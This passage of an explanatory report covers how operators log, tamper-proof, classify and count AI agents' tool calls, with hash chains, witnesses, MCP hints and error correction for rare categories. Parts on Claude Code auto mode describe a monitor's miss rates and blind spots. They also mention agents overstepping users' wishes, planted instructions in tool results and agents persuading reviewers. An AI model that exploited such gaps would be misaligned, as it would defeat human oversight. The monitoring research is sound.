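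Agents can also hand work to other agents. If the invoice agent passes the payment to a specialised payments agent, a record that names only the second agent can't be traced back to the clerk. Sharif proposes giving agents that work in parallel separate sessions and requiring the first agent's log entry for the handover to include the new session's number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends saving the whole chain of delegation at the time of the call, because the credentials used for the call may show only the last link. It also warns that links between records take more resources to store and search than any other part of a log. Copying the clerk's identity into every subagent's entries takes fewer resources and is enough to answer the most common question, which is whom the agent was acting for.

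### Secrets and retention periods

Arguments and results can contain passwords, account numbers and medical details. A logger can search for these and remove them before saving the entry. Halo-record, a small open-source package by Brian Kuan for recording what agents do, hashes arguments and keeps a redacted summary, but never stores the raw arguments. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that the redaction relies on patterns for common types of secrets and personal data. These patterns can find card numbers, which have a standard form, but will probably miss a password in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

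Sharif goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit log, allowing only their hashes. This helps protect privacy, but nobody can add up payments from their hashes. Predictable data can also still be guessed, because someone who knows the payee and the reference can hash every possible amount until one matches. There are only 10 million amounts up to €100,000, counting every cent, and an ordinary computer can try them all in seconds. Mixing a secret random value into the data before hashing it prevents this.

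A better arrangement keeps the amount, currency, category and last digits of the account in the log, and encrypts the full arguments in a separate store that fewer people can open. Both Sharif and OpenTelemetry describe a separate store for full content. Passwords and access keys shouldn't go in either place, but the log should include a label showing which credential the agent used.

Sharif recommends keeping records for at least six months, or 12 months for high-risk systems, and laws set minimum periods for some operators. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a million records at Sharif's recommended maximum size of 64 kilobytes would take up about 64 gigabytes. Privacy is a stronger reason to delete records, but it applies mostly to the content of the calls. An operator can delete the text of emails after a few weeks and keep the dates, categories and amounts for years.

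An operator shouldn't count on the model provider to have a spare copy of the log. Under no-logging terms like those Chan and colleagues described, the operator's own log may be the only record of what the model received and wrote. A provider that does keep requests may delete them before a supplier notices an unpaid invoice.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A *hash chain* makes it possible to detect changes to a log. Each record has a hash that a program computes from the record itself and the hash before it:

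h_i = H(record_i, h_(i−1))

Here h_i is the hash of record i, and H is the hash function, usually SHA-256, whose output is written as 64 characters. The first record has no predecessor, so *halo-record*, the package's own page, specifies 64 zeros in place of the earlier hash.

Suppose the clerk's session has one record for each of its eight calls, and the payment is record 6. Someone later changes the amount in that record from €4,200 to €2,400. When an auditor's program recomputes h_6 from the altered record, the result doesn't match the h_6 in the log. Replacing h_6 alone wouldn't hide the change, because h_7 depends on the old h_6, and h_8 depends on h_7. The person would have to recompute h_7 and h_8 as well.

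The hash calculation uses no secret, so anyone can check the chain, but anyone who controls the log can also recompute the hashes. The operator could remove the payment, renumber the remaining records, recompute their hashes in seconds and present a consistent chain of seven records.

As *aiAuthZ* explains, someone with enough access can rewrite the whole log, and only a comparison with something stored elsewhere will reveal it. Help Net Security and the package's own page both overstate what a chain held by the operator proves. They claim it proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, and fails only to show whether any are missing. But an operator can recompute the hashes as easily after an edit as after a deletion.

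### What an outside witness adds

A *witness* is someone outside the operator's control who regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. The witness doesn't need to see the records. Suppose the witness stores the number 1,000,000 and the hash h_1,000,000 at the end of the month. The operator then deletes the record of one payment and recomputes the chain, which now has 999,999 records. If the operator adds a harmless record to restore the number, the last hash still won't match the one the witness stored.

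The count also lets an auditor check the log after it has grown. If the log now has 1,030,000 records, the auditor recomputes the chain only up to record 1,000,000 and compares the resulting hash with the one the witness stored.

A witness protects only the records that existed when it last stored a hash. If it stores one hash a day, an operator could rewrite up to a day's records, covering about 33,000 calls by the company's agents, without being caught. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security system for robots controlled by language models, suggests matching the interval to the risk and, in high-risk settings, storing a new hash with an outside witness after every privileged action. The company could do this for its payments by contacting the witness 100 more times a month. Covering every irreversible call would take 8,000 contacts.

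A witness cannot detect an action that the operator never recorded. The witness in Halo-record shows only that no record has disappeared since the last stored hash, though Halo-record's page presents it as the way to prove completeness. If a payment bypasses the recorder, the chain is valid and matches the witness even though the payment is missing, and someone has to check the bank statement to find it.

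A chain can also preserve a false record. *arcaeon ledger*, the page of another small logging project, warns users that a hallucination is still a hallucination even in a tamper-evident record. Similarly, if the software puts a payment in the "read" category, the hashes will preserve that mistake.

The witness can take several forms, as long as the operator doesn't control the stored hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a local hash chain with regular entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep. *aiAuthZ* suggests a public log or storage in which nobody can overwrite files. A customer's own server would also work if the operator can't change its contents.

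Kuan intends to fund halo-record by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in telling operators they need one. But he is right that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to a customer. He told Help Net Security that most adopters of halo-record so far were engineers and security researchers trying it out, though he expects insurers and standards such as AIUC-1 to create demand. One line of code wraps the agent, which makes the package easy to install but also puts the recorder inside the agent's program. An operator whose agent has a command line should keep the log file somewhere the agent can't reach.

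A legitimate change to the log format can also break a hash chain. *waxseal*, the page of a logging package, describes a company that changed which fields it included in the hash without recording a version number. Every old record then failed the check, as if someone had tampered with the entire history. Each record should therefore include its format version.

### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

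Checking a single record against a witnessed hash can be slow. If the disputed payment is record 600,000 of 1,000,000, the auditor needs the 400,000 records after it to recompute the last hash. The bank or supplier in the dispute should not see most of those records.

A *Merkle tree* solves this by combining hashes in pairs. In the clerk's session, a program hashes each of the eight records. It then combines hashes 1 and 2 into a new hash, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, leaving four hashes. It combines those four into two, and the two into one, called the *root*. The witness stores the root.

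To prove that the payment, record 6, is in the tree, the operator gives the auditor the record and three hashes: the hash of record 5, the combined hash of records 7 and 8, and the combined hash of records 1 to 4. The auditor hashes the payment record, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn and compares the final hash with the root. If they match, the auditor knows that the payment record was in the tree when the witness stored the root, without having seen the other seven records.

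Each time the log doubles in size, the proof that a record is in it grows by one hash. For a log of 1,000,000 records, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, because 20 doublings give 1,048,576. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists ProofTrail as a project that provides such proofs for tool calls. These proofs show only that a record is present, so an operator could prove all 100 payments in the log and still have made another payment that was never recorded.

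### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

People may have a legal right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record breaks the chain. Sharif proposes replacing the record with a *tombstone*, which contains the original record's number, time and hash, and the reason for the deletion. The checking program uses the stored hash to connect the records on either side. But the chain doesn't protect the new text in the tombstone, so an operator could later change the stated reason without breaking any link.

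*aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from the decisions and hashes of the content, and keeping the encrypted content outside the calculation. When the retention period ends, the software clears the content and records this in the chain. The whole chain can still be verified, and an auditor can still see what was decided.

The invented company could use this method to clear the content of its 900,000 reads after a few months, while keeping the full records of its 100 payments for much longer. Its sensitive-data labels have to be right before then, because nobody can check them once the content is gone.

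## Assigning calls to categories and measuring the errors

Nobody can label a million calls a month by hand, so software has to label most of them. It can copy a label that the tool's developer supplied, apply fixed rules to the tool's name, or use a model to classify either the tool's description or the call itself. All of these methods produce errors. When a category is rare, even a small error rate can make the reported count several times too large.

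### Labels from the tool's developer

MCP lets a developer attach four true-or-false hints to a tool. The current schema from Model Context Protocol defines them as follows.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the developer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additions | True |
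| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended range of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. If a payment tool is idempotent, repeating the same call after a timeout won't cause a double payment.

The defaults treat a tool without hints as possibly destructive. This makes sense for software that has to determine whether to ask for confirmation, but it inflates counts of destructive actions. Suppose a tenth of the invented company's reads go through tools without hints. A program that applied the defaults would count those 90,000 reads as possibly destructive, when the company made only 1,900 permanent deletions. This could easily happen, since Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that many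 servers have no hints. A report should therefore list calls to tools without hints as unlabelled.

The hints also don't match the company's categories. A payment tool and an email tool could have identical hints: not read-only, not destructive (both only add something) and open-world. No hint covers money or private data. "Destructive" also doesn't mean irreversible. Sending an email only adds a message but can't be undone, while overwriting a spreadsheet is destructive but easily undone if the company has a copy.

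Developers can also get the hints wrong, or lie. The schema warns that software should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server, because a server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete files with it. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how software could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every flag a hint and leaving each application to decide how much to trust it. A company has good reason to rely on hints from a server it wrote itself, but not from one it downloaded from a stranger.

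A working group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is considering whether tools should also attach hints to their results, and whether software should work out some hints when a call runs. `execute_sql` could then have a different label for each command.

### Rules and models that read tool descriptions

A keyword rule might classify every tool with "delete" in its name as a deletion and every tool with "get" in its name as a read. Such rules take almost no compute, always give the same answer, and are easy for an auditor to check. But a rule based on the word "delete" will miss a tool called `sync_folder` that removes any file missing from the other copy.

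Yan compared keyword rules with a language model that reads a tool's name, description and list of inputs. From the collection of 538 tools, Yan chose 120 for the test, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled all 120 independently. Their agreement on types of action, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.88. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

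alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The three people therefore disagreed only 12% as much as they would have by chance. Their agreement is high enough for their consensus to serve as a reference, and Yan compared four automatic methods with it.

| Method | Main action matches | All action labels match |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with written definitions | 90.0% | 72.5% |
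| Keywords in the name or description | 78.3% | 43.3% |
| Broad permission level (read, write or administer) | 75.8% | 16.7% |
| Labels of the tool with the most similar text | 45.8% | 43.3% |

A tool can have several labels. If people label a tool "send" and "delete" and the model labels it only "send", the model could match people's label for the main action but not their full set of labels. The invented company needs the full set because it counts each call in its most serious category, which may not be the tool's main action.

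The model's 72.5% slightly overstates its accuracy, because Yan used 20 of the 120 tools to improve the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model matched all the action labels for 69.0% of tools. It matched the human labels for data sensitivity on 77.8% and for external effects on 86.9%.

Yan then simulated rules that blocked every tool in a category. The rules missed 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools outside it. Sending the model's least confident answers to a person reduced the share missed to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. This helped only a little because the model was usually confident, even when it was wrong, and its confidence was below the cut-off for only 3 of the 120 tools.

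The model also labeled some tools inconsistently. Yan had it label ten difficult and ten clear tools ten times each. Five of the difficult tools received varying action labels, while the labels for the clear tools never changed. Yan's software saves the first answer and reuses it, which keeps a tool's label consistent from call to call but can also preserve a wrong answer. An operator should have a person check the saved labels, and recheck them whenever a developer changes a tool's description.

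Because the test set was deliberately hard, the model would probably do better on a typical company's tools. But Yan didn't test misleading descriptions, and the three people read the same descriptions as the model without running the tools. If a tool described as a search also deleted files, the people and the model could both label it "read", and the model's answer would count as correct.

### Tools that can do almost anything

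General-purpose tools defeat any method that gives each tool a fixed label. Suppose an agent uses a command-line tool to run this:

`ls old-invoices && rm -r old-invoices`

The first part lists a folder's contents. If that succeeds, `&&` makes the computer run the second part, which deletes the folder. As with `execute_sql`, neither the tool's name nor an accurate description of the tool would reveal the deletion.

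No fixed label for this tool would work. Suppose the company's agents use it 10,000 times a month and 50 of those commands permanently delete something. If the company labels the tool "read", it misses all 50 deletions. If it labels the tool "permanent deletion", it reports 9,950 deletions that never happened, more than five times the 1,900 real ones. Recording both labels for every call has the same problem as the second option, because counting each call under its most serious category would still count all 10,000 as deletions.

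The software has to look at the command itself. Under the company's rule, the example counts as one deletion because deleting is more serious than listing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that reviews a coding agent's actions and similarly counts a chain of commands joined by `&&` as a single action.

But the text of a command may not be enough to categorize it either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What `make clean` deletes depends on the project's Makefile. In one project it deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. Browsers create the same problem. A click at the same position might close a cookie notice on one page and confirm a payment on the next.

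Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace and records what changes. A model reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep or discard the changes. To test Caper, they made 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and gave each task a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With it, the model blocked 1.0% of the safe twins and 84.3% of the dangerous tasks' harmful commands.

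Guessing the effects didn't work nearly as well. When the same model predicted what each command would do from its text and the files it mentioned, it prevented slightly more harm but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

Labeling calls for a log is easier than what Caper does, because the software can wait until the call has finished. It can choose the category by comparing the list of files before and after a command, or by using the number of deleted rows that a database reports. The company can still save a provisional category before the call runs, as its two-entry method requires, and correct it in the second entry. But comparing files doesn't reveal a payment made through a browser, or a command that read private data without changing anything.

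### Published error rates for models that read calls

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of a model that reviews individual calls. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in this mode on every plan. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a call, and removes the tools' results because attackers could plant instructions in them.

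Auto mode decides whether to block an action but doesn't sort actions into categories. Its *miss rate* is the share of actions it should have blocked that it allowed, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions it blocked. Anthropic measured both rates on several sets of actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the largest human comparison, a test with 1,053 paid participants.

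| Test of auto mode | Actions | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employees' ordinary calls | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands also shown to people | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
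| Ji and colleagues: all changes made by the agent | 253 | 81.0% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues: only changes the model reviewed | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions. If those actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues' 81.0% is partly due to auto mode's design, which allows edits to files inside a project without showing them to the reviewing model. Such edits made up 36.8% of the changes in their test.

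Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on their hidden-harm tasks, using a different company's model as the reviewer. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when nothing reviewed the agent's commands. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the safe twins.

These figures are compatible, since Ji and colleagues say their requests were very different from ordinary use. But the product's miss rate was 5.7% in one test and 81.0% in another, so an operator can't simply copy a published rate into its report. It has to measure the errors on a sample of its own calls.

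Sorting actions into categories may also be easier than auto mode's task. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous, for example because it deleted something, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A model that only had to identify a deletion would have got those cases right.

An operator needs correct labels to measure errors against, and users' approvals are a poor source of them. In a test with paid participants, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Participants refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The participants may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Even so, an operator should have several people independently label calls using written definitions,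 as Yan did.

### How errors inflate a rare category

Of the invented company's 1,000,000 calls in the month, 8,000 are irreversible. As an illustration, suppose a model tries to identify them and its error rates per call are Yan's 14% and 4%.

| | Flagged as irreversible | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible calls | 6,880 | 1,120 | 8,000 |
| Other calls | 39,680 | 952,320 | 992,000 |
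| Total | 46,560 | 953,440 | 1,000,000 |

The model finds 86% of the irreversible calls, which is 6,880. It also wrongly flags 4% of the other 992,000 calls, which is 39,680. The company would therefore report that 4.66% of calls were irreversible, when the true figure is 0.8%. Only about 15% of the flagged calls are irreversible, so someone checking them would find roughly six false alarms for every correct flag.

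False alarms outnumber the correct flags because there are 124 times as many other calls as irreversible ones. The problem is far worse for payments. With the same error rates, the model would find 86 of the 100 payments and wrongly flag 39,996 other calls, so only one flag in 466 would be a payment.

A classifier that is good at preventing harm can still be inaccurate for counting harmful actions. Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's reviewing model, which works in two stages. The first stage, a quick check, missed 6.6% of the real unwanted actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flagged. Together, the two stages missed 17% of the unwanted actions but wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls.

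Suppose these were the rates for recognising irreversible calls. The first stage alone would flag 91,792 of the company's calls, and 8% of those flags would be correct. Both stages together would flag 10,608, and 63% would be correct. A company that wants to stop as many dangerous calls as possible might prefer the first stage alone, but the two stages together would give a much more accurate count of irreversible calls.

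Yan's rates are per tool, and the rates per call can be very different. If the company makes all its payments through one tool and the model gives that tool a fixed label, either all 100 payments are counted or none are. If one tool makes 1,800 of the 1,900 permanent deletions, mislabeling it means missing about 95% of them. An operator should first check the labels of its busiest tools and of any tool that can make payments.

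### Correcting the total

If the company knows its error rates, it can work back from the flagged share to the true share. Let p be the true share of irreversible calls, m the miss rate, f the false-alarm rate and a the share of calls that the model flags. The flagged calls are the irreversible calls it finds plus its false alarms:

a = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives:

p = (a − f) / (1 − m − f)

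Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the company, it gives:

p = (0.04656 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.14 − 0.04) = 0.00656 / 0.82 = 0.008

This recovers the true 0.8%, but only because the false-alarm rate is exactly right. The table below shows the results if the company's estimate of f is slightly different and the model still flags 4.656% of calls.

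| Estimated false-alarm rate | Corrected share of irreversible calls | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.40% | About 14,000 |
| 4.0% | 0.80% | 8,000 |
| 4.5% | 0.19% | About 1,900 |
| 5.0% | −0.42% | Impossible |

Estimating f as 3.5% instead of 4% raises the corrected share from 0.8% to 1.4%. Errors in estimating the miss rate m matter much less. Estimating m as 20% instead of 14% raises the corrected share from 0.8% to 0.86%.

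The company could estimate f by having people check a random sample of calls that aren't irreversible. To know a rate of about 4% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, it would need to check about 5,900 calls. Even then, the corrected total could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 14,000. To get within a tenth of a point, it would need to check almost 150,000 calls. Yan's test set of 120 tools is far too small to estimate the rate this precisely, even for a company with the same kinds of tools.

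The error rates must also come from calls like the ones in the report. If the model often mistakes file edits for deletions and the agents start editing twice as many files, the false-alarm rate f rises. Using last month's f would then make irreversible actions appear to have increased.

Sometimes the formula can't help. In Ji and colleagues' test on ambiguous requests, the reviewing model blocked 29.7% of the actions it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to slightly more than 100%, which makes the formula's denominator negative. A block told an observer almost nothing about whether an action was acceptable, and no calculation can recover information missing from the labels.

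Correcting the total, even perfectly, doesn't identify the 39,680 false alarms or the 1,120 missed calls, so an investigator searching the log for a particular deletion could still fail to find it.

### Using the model for fewer calls

The company would do better to avoid most of the guessing by hand-labeling its single-purpose tools, such as `create_payment` and `get_weather`, because each always does the same kind of thing. It then needs a model only for calls to command lines, browsers and other general-purpose tools.

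Suppose 950,000 of the month's calls go through tools that staff have labelled correctly, including 7,000 of the irreversible calls. The other 50,000 go through general-purpose tools and include the remaining 1,000 irreversible calls. With the same error rates, the model correctly flags 860 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1,960 of the other 49,000. The company reports 7,000 + 860 + 1,960 = 9,820 calls as irreversible, or 0.98% of all calls, and 80% of those reported are irreversible.

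The correction also becomes much less sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. The model flags 2,820 of the 50,000 calls, or 5.64%. With the right false-alarm rate, the formula gives 1,000 irreversible calls in this group, and with 3.5% it gives about 1,300. The same half-point error that added 6,000 calls to the company's total now adds only about 300.

Each log entry should record whether the category came from a developer's hint, a person, a fixed rule or a model, and which version of the rule or model assigned it. The company can then estimate error rates for each method. If it replaces the model in June and still has the content of May's calls, it can run the new model on them to find out how much of any change in the totals comes from the new model.

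## Building an aggregate report

Once every log entry has a category, the company can count the month's entries in each one. It should first decide who will read the report and why, because readers need different totals from the same log. A manager who sets the approval limit for payments wants to know how many payments fell just below it. An auditor wants totals to compare with the bank statement, and a regulator who oversees several companies wants categories that all the companies define the same way.

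Suppose the report is for the company's directors, who must decide which actions its agents may take without a person's approval. Opening with the total number of calls would not help them much, because 90% of those calls are reads and nobody proposes requiring approval for each read.

### Choosing what to count

Suppose also that the company runs its agents for 25,000 small businesses, and that the month's 1,000,000 calls came from 125,000 sessions. The agents made their 100 payments in 95 of those sessions, on behalf of 60 customers, so the share of activity that involves payments depends on whether you measure it by calls, sessions or customers.

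| Unit | With payments | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Sessions | 95 | 125,000 | 0.076% |
| Customers | 60 | 25,000 | 0.24% |

None of these shares gives any hint that a single payment made up 48% of the money.

The directors need the number of calls to estimate how much labour it would take to check every payment, and the number of customers to estimate how many businesses a fault in the payment tool could affect. The share of customers using the payment tool is 24 times the share of calls that are payments. To judge how much damage a single mistake could do, the directors need the dollar amount, or the number of records deleted or recipients reached.

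One task can take more than one session. If an agent crashes halfway through paying an invoice and the customer starts it again, the log has two sessions for one task. To count tasks, the company needs an identifier that comes from outside the agent, such as the invoice number. This is extra work, but tasks are the best unit for comparing one version of an agent with the next, because the number of invoices doesn't depend on how the agent pays them.

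### Denominators, periods and breakdowns

Suppose the company requires a person to approve any payment above $1,000. Forty of the month's payments were above the limit. A person approved 38 of them, worth $221,000, and the other two went through without approval. The company could truthfully report that a person approved 38% of payments, 95% of the payments that needed approval, or 88% of the money. A director who saw only the 38% might think the control was failing badly, while one who saw only the 88% might never ask about the two exceptions. A better report would print "38 of 40" and explain what happened to the other two.

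Refusals should also be reported as a share of attempted calls. The 1,000,000 calls include only those that ran, so refused calls have to be added to get the number attempted. For example, if 100 payments ran and the software refused another 14, the agents attempted 114, and the refusal rate is 14 in 114, or about 12%.

A month is long enough to compare counts of reads but short for payments, which are rarer. If payments are independent, a company that averages 100 a month will have between 80 and 120 in about 95% of months. A rise from 96 to 100 is therefore within normal variation, and the report shouldn't call it an increase in risk.

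The most recent month also tends to look the safest, because mistakes take time to be discovered. A supplier may complain about a missing payment after three weeks, and a customer may not look for a deleted file until the end of the year. To compare months fairly, the company can count each month's confirmed errors after the same delay, for example June's as of 10 July and May's as of 10 June.

The directors will want a breakdown by category and by whether a person approved the action. Further splits quickly become useless for rare actions. If the company divides its figures by ten agents and four types of customer, it has 40 groups averaging 2.5 payments each.

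### Why averages hide the actions that matter

The average payment was $2,500. The median, the middle amount by size, was at most $1,000, because 60 of the 100 payments were at or below the approval limit. A director who saw only these two figures would not know that one payment was for $120,000.

Average risk scores are worse at showing changes in rare, high-risk actions. Suppose the company gives every payment a risk score of 10 and every other call a score of 1. The average over the month is 1.0009. If the number of payments doubles the next month and the total number of calls stays the same, the average rises to 1.0018, and a report rounded to one decimal place would show 1.0 for both months.

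Anthropic found that the median time Claude Code works before it stops was about 45 seconds, and that it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Meanwhile, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anyone tracking only the median would have missed this increase. Anthropic likewise warns that its reassuring averages for risk can obscure the most extreme uses.

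Even a high percentile can be too coarse to show rare actions. One call in a thousand is 1,000 of the company's calls, ten times its number of payments. For such actions, the company should list the largest ones instead.

### What to put beside the counts

Along with the number of actions in each category, the directors need to know how many a person approved, how many the software refused, how many someone later reversed and how many turned out to be mistakes.

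Approvals are easy to count, but the count is little evidence of how carefully people looked. In Anthropic's test, paid participants approved most of the dangerous commands. If the log records the times of each request and approval, the company can also report how long people took, which is some evidence of care. For example, a director who approved 38 payments in two minutes probably didn't read them.

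Some reversals happen because customers change their minds, not because the agent made a mistake. Many mistakes are never reversed, because nobody can undo them or nobody noticed them. The number of confirmed errors is therefore a minimum. It is also a poor basis for comparing categories, since a supplier who doesn't get paid will complain, but a customer whose bank records an agent opened by mistake will probably never find out.

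The separate line for unclassified calls is useful only if the software may leave a call unclassified. If it must always choose a category, the line will be empty and the doubtful calls will be scattered among the other categories. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers about this in surveys of conversations, using the example of asking a model for every user's attitude to running. The model might classify someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary activity. The error is more serious when the question is about harm, because a model that must name a problem in every conversation will find one. Anthropic advises giving the model an explicit answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations first.

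### When a trend isn't a trend

Directors will compare this month with the last one, and three kinds of change can make the comparison misleading even if every count is right.

A new model may do the same work with fewer calls. Suppose an update lets the company's agents read several files with one command, and reads fall from 900,000 to 400,000. Total calls fall to 500,000, and payments rise from 0.01% of calls to 0.02%, although the agents still make 100 payments. The company can avoid this distortion by reporting payments per 1,000 sessions or per 1,000 invoices. It can also compare short periods just before and after an update, when little else has had time to change. Anthropic sampled Claude Code conversations this way for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, by choosing a period that included the release of a new model. The comparison can still be skewed, because the people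 who switch to a new model first may use it for different work.

A change in the mix of customers can have an even stranger effect. Suppose software firms make 800,000 of the company's calls, of which 0.5% are irreversible, and shops make the other 200,000, of which 2% are irreversible. Each group accounts for 4,000 irreversible calls, so the total is still 8,000, or 0.8% of all calls. Then the company signs up many more software firms, and the number of calls from software firms doubles.

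| | Calls | Irreversible calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms | 1,600,000 | 8,000 | 0.5% |
| Shops | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Total | 1,800,000 | 12,000 | 0.67% |

The overall share has fallen from 0.8% to 0.67%, which looks like good news. But the agents took 50% more irreversible actions, and neither group of customers changed its behaviour at all. The company should report the two groups separately. If it wants a single figure, it can keep the old weights of 80% and 20%:

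0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%

The shift in customers no longer affects this figure, which would change only if agents started behaving differently within a group. Anthropic faced the same difficulty when Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people were also returning from holiday to more tightly defined work. Anthropic thought both had probably contributed but couldn't separate their effects.

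The third kind of change is a new definition, such as counting calendar invitations as messages instead of reversible writes from June onward. Suppose the agents had sent 1,400 calendar invitations to outsiders in May.

| | May, old definition | May, new definition | June, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible writes | 90,500 | 89,100 | 92,000 |
| Messages | 4,400 | 5,800 | 6,000 |
| All irreversible calls | 6,346 | 7,746 | 8,000 |

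Under the new definition, the number of messages rose by 3% from May to June, but printing May's old figure next to June's new one would make the increase look like 36%.

To restate May's figure, the company applies the new definition to May's log entries and publishes the result beside the old figure, with the date of the change. It shouldn't silently overwrite the old figure, because a director who kept last month's report would notice the mismatch and might reasonably suspect tampering.

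Older months are harder to recalculate if the company has deleted the details it needs. It can estimate them from May, for which it has both figures. The new definition raised May's message count from 4,400 to 5,800, a factor of about 1.32. If April had 4,000 messages under the old definition, it would have had about 5,270 under the new one. This assumes that the ratio of invitations to other messages was the same in April as in May, so the company should label the figure as an estimate. If that assumption is doubtful, it is better to start a new series in May and leave a visible gap.

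### A one-page report

Here is a report that the company might give its directors, with invented details added to the month's figures. The counts include any corrections for classifier error.

**Agent actions in June 2026: report to the directors, 10 July 2026**

The directors are asked to decide whether a person should approve every deletion of more than 100 records.

| Category | June | May, on June's definition | Refused in June | Approved by a person | Reversed by 10 July | Errors confirmed by 10 July |
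|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100 | 96 | 14 | 38 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent deletions | 1,900 | 1,850 | 230 | 410 | 0 | 6 |
| Messages | 6,000 | 5,800 | 85 | 900 | 0 | 24 |
| Reversible writes | 92,000 | 89,100 | 640 | 3,100 | 1,150 | 310 |
| Reads | 900,000 | 870,000 | 2,100 | 0 | Not applicable | 12 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 966,846 | 3,069 | 4,448 | 1,152 | 355 |

| Subject | Details for June |
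|---|---|
| Money | Agents paid $250,000, of which one payment was $120,000 (48%). |
| Payments above $1,000 | A person approved 38 of 40. A faulty rule let the other two through, for $5,000 in total. |
| Largest deletion | One call deleted 3,200 customer records, with approval. |
| Largest message | One email went to 1,400 recipients, without approval. |
| Private data | 9,000 reads opened bank or health records. |
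| Unresolved | One more payment, for $900, timed out. The bank has not yet confirmed whether it went through. |
| Unclassified | The software could not classify 600 calls (0.06%). Staff labelled them all by hand, 40 of them as permanent deletions. |
| Changes since May | Calendar invitations to outsiders now count as messages. The model is the same. |
| Missing | The report leaves out AI tools that staff use through personal accounts, any action that bypassed the recorder, and errors that nobody has noticed yet. |

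The directors can see from this that agents made 1,490 permanent deletions without anyone's approval, that at least six of the month's deletions were mistakes, and that nobody has been able to reverse any. This is much more useful for their decision than knowing that 0.8% of calls were irreversible. They don't yet know how many of the 1,490 deletions involved more than 100 records, and would probably ask for that number next.

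The 600 unclassified calls were a tiny share of the total, but one in 15 of them was a permanent deletion, compared with about one in 526 of all calls. Calls that the software can't classify can be much riskier than average, so the company can't assume that they resemble the rest.

### How Clio summarises conversations that nobody reads

The directors can see these details because the company already holds the log, but publishing them could reveal who was involved. If only one customer is big enough to pay a $120,000 bill, its competitors may be able to guess who it was, and a report on a handful of health-related sessions might identify a patient.

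Model providers have the same problem on a much larger scale, since they want to know what millions of people do with their models without having staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Clio works in five steps.

1. **Extraction.** A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so a request to pay a named supplier's invoice might become "pay a business invoice". Ordinary software can extract simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
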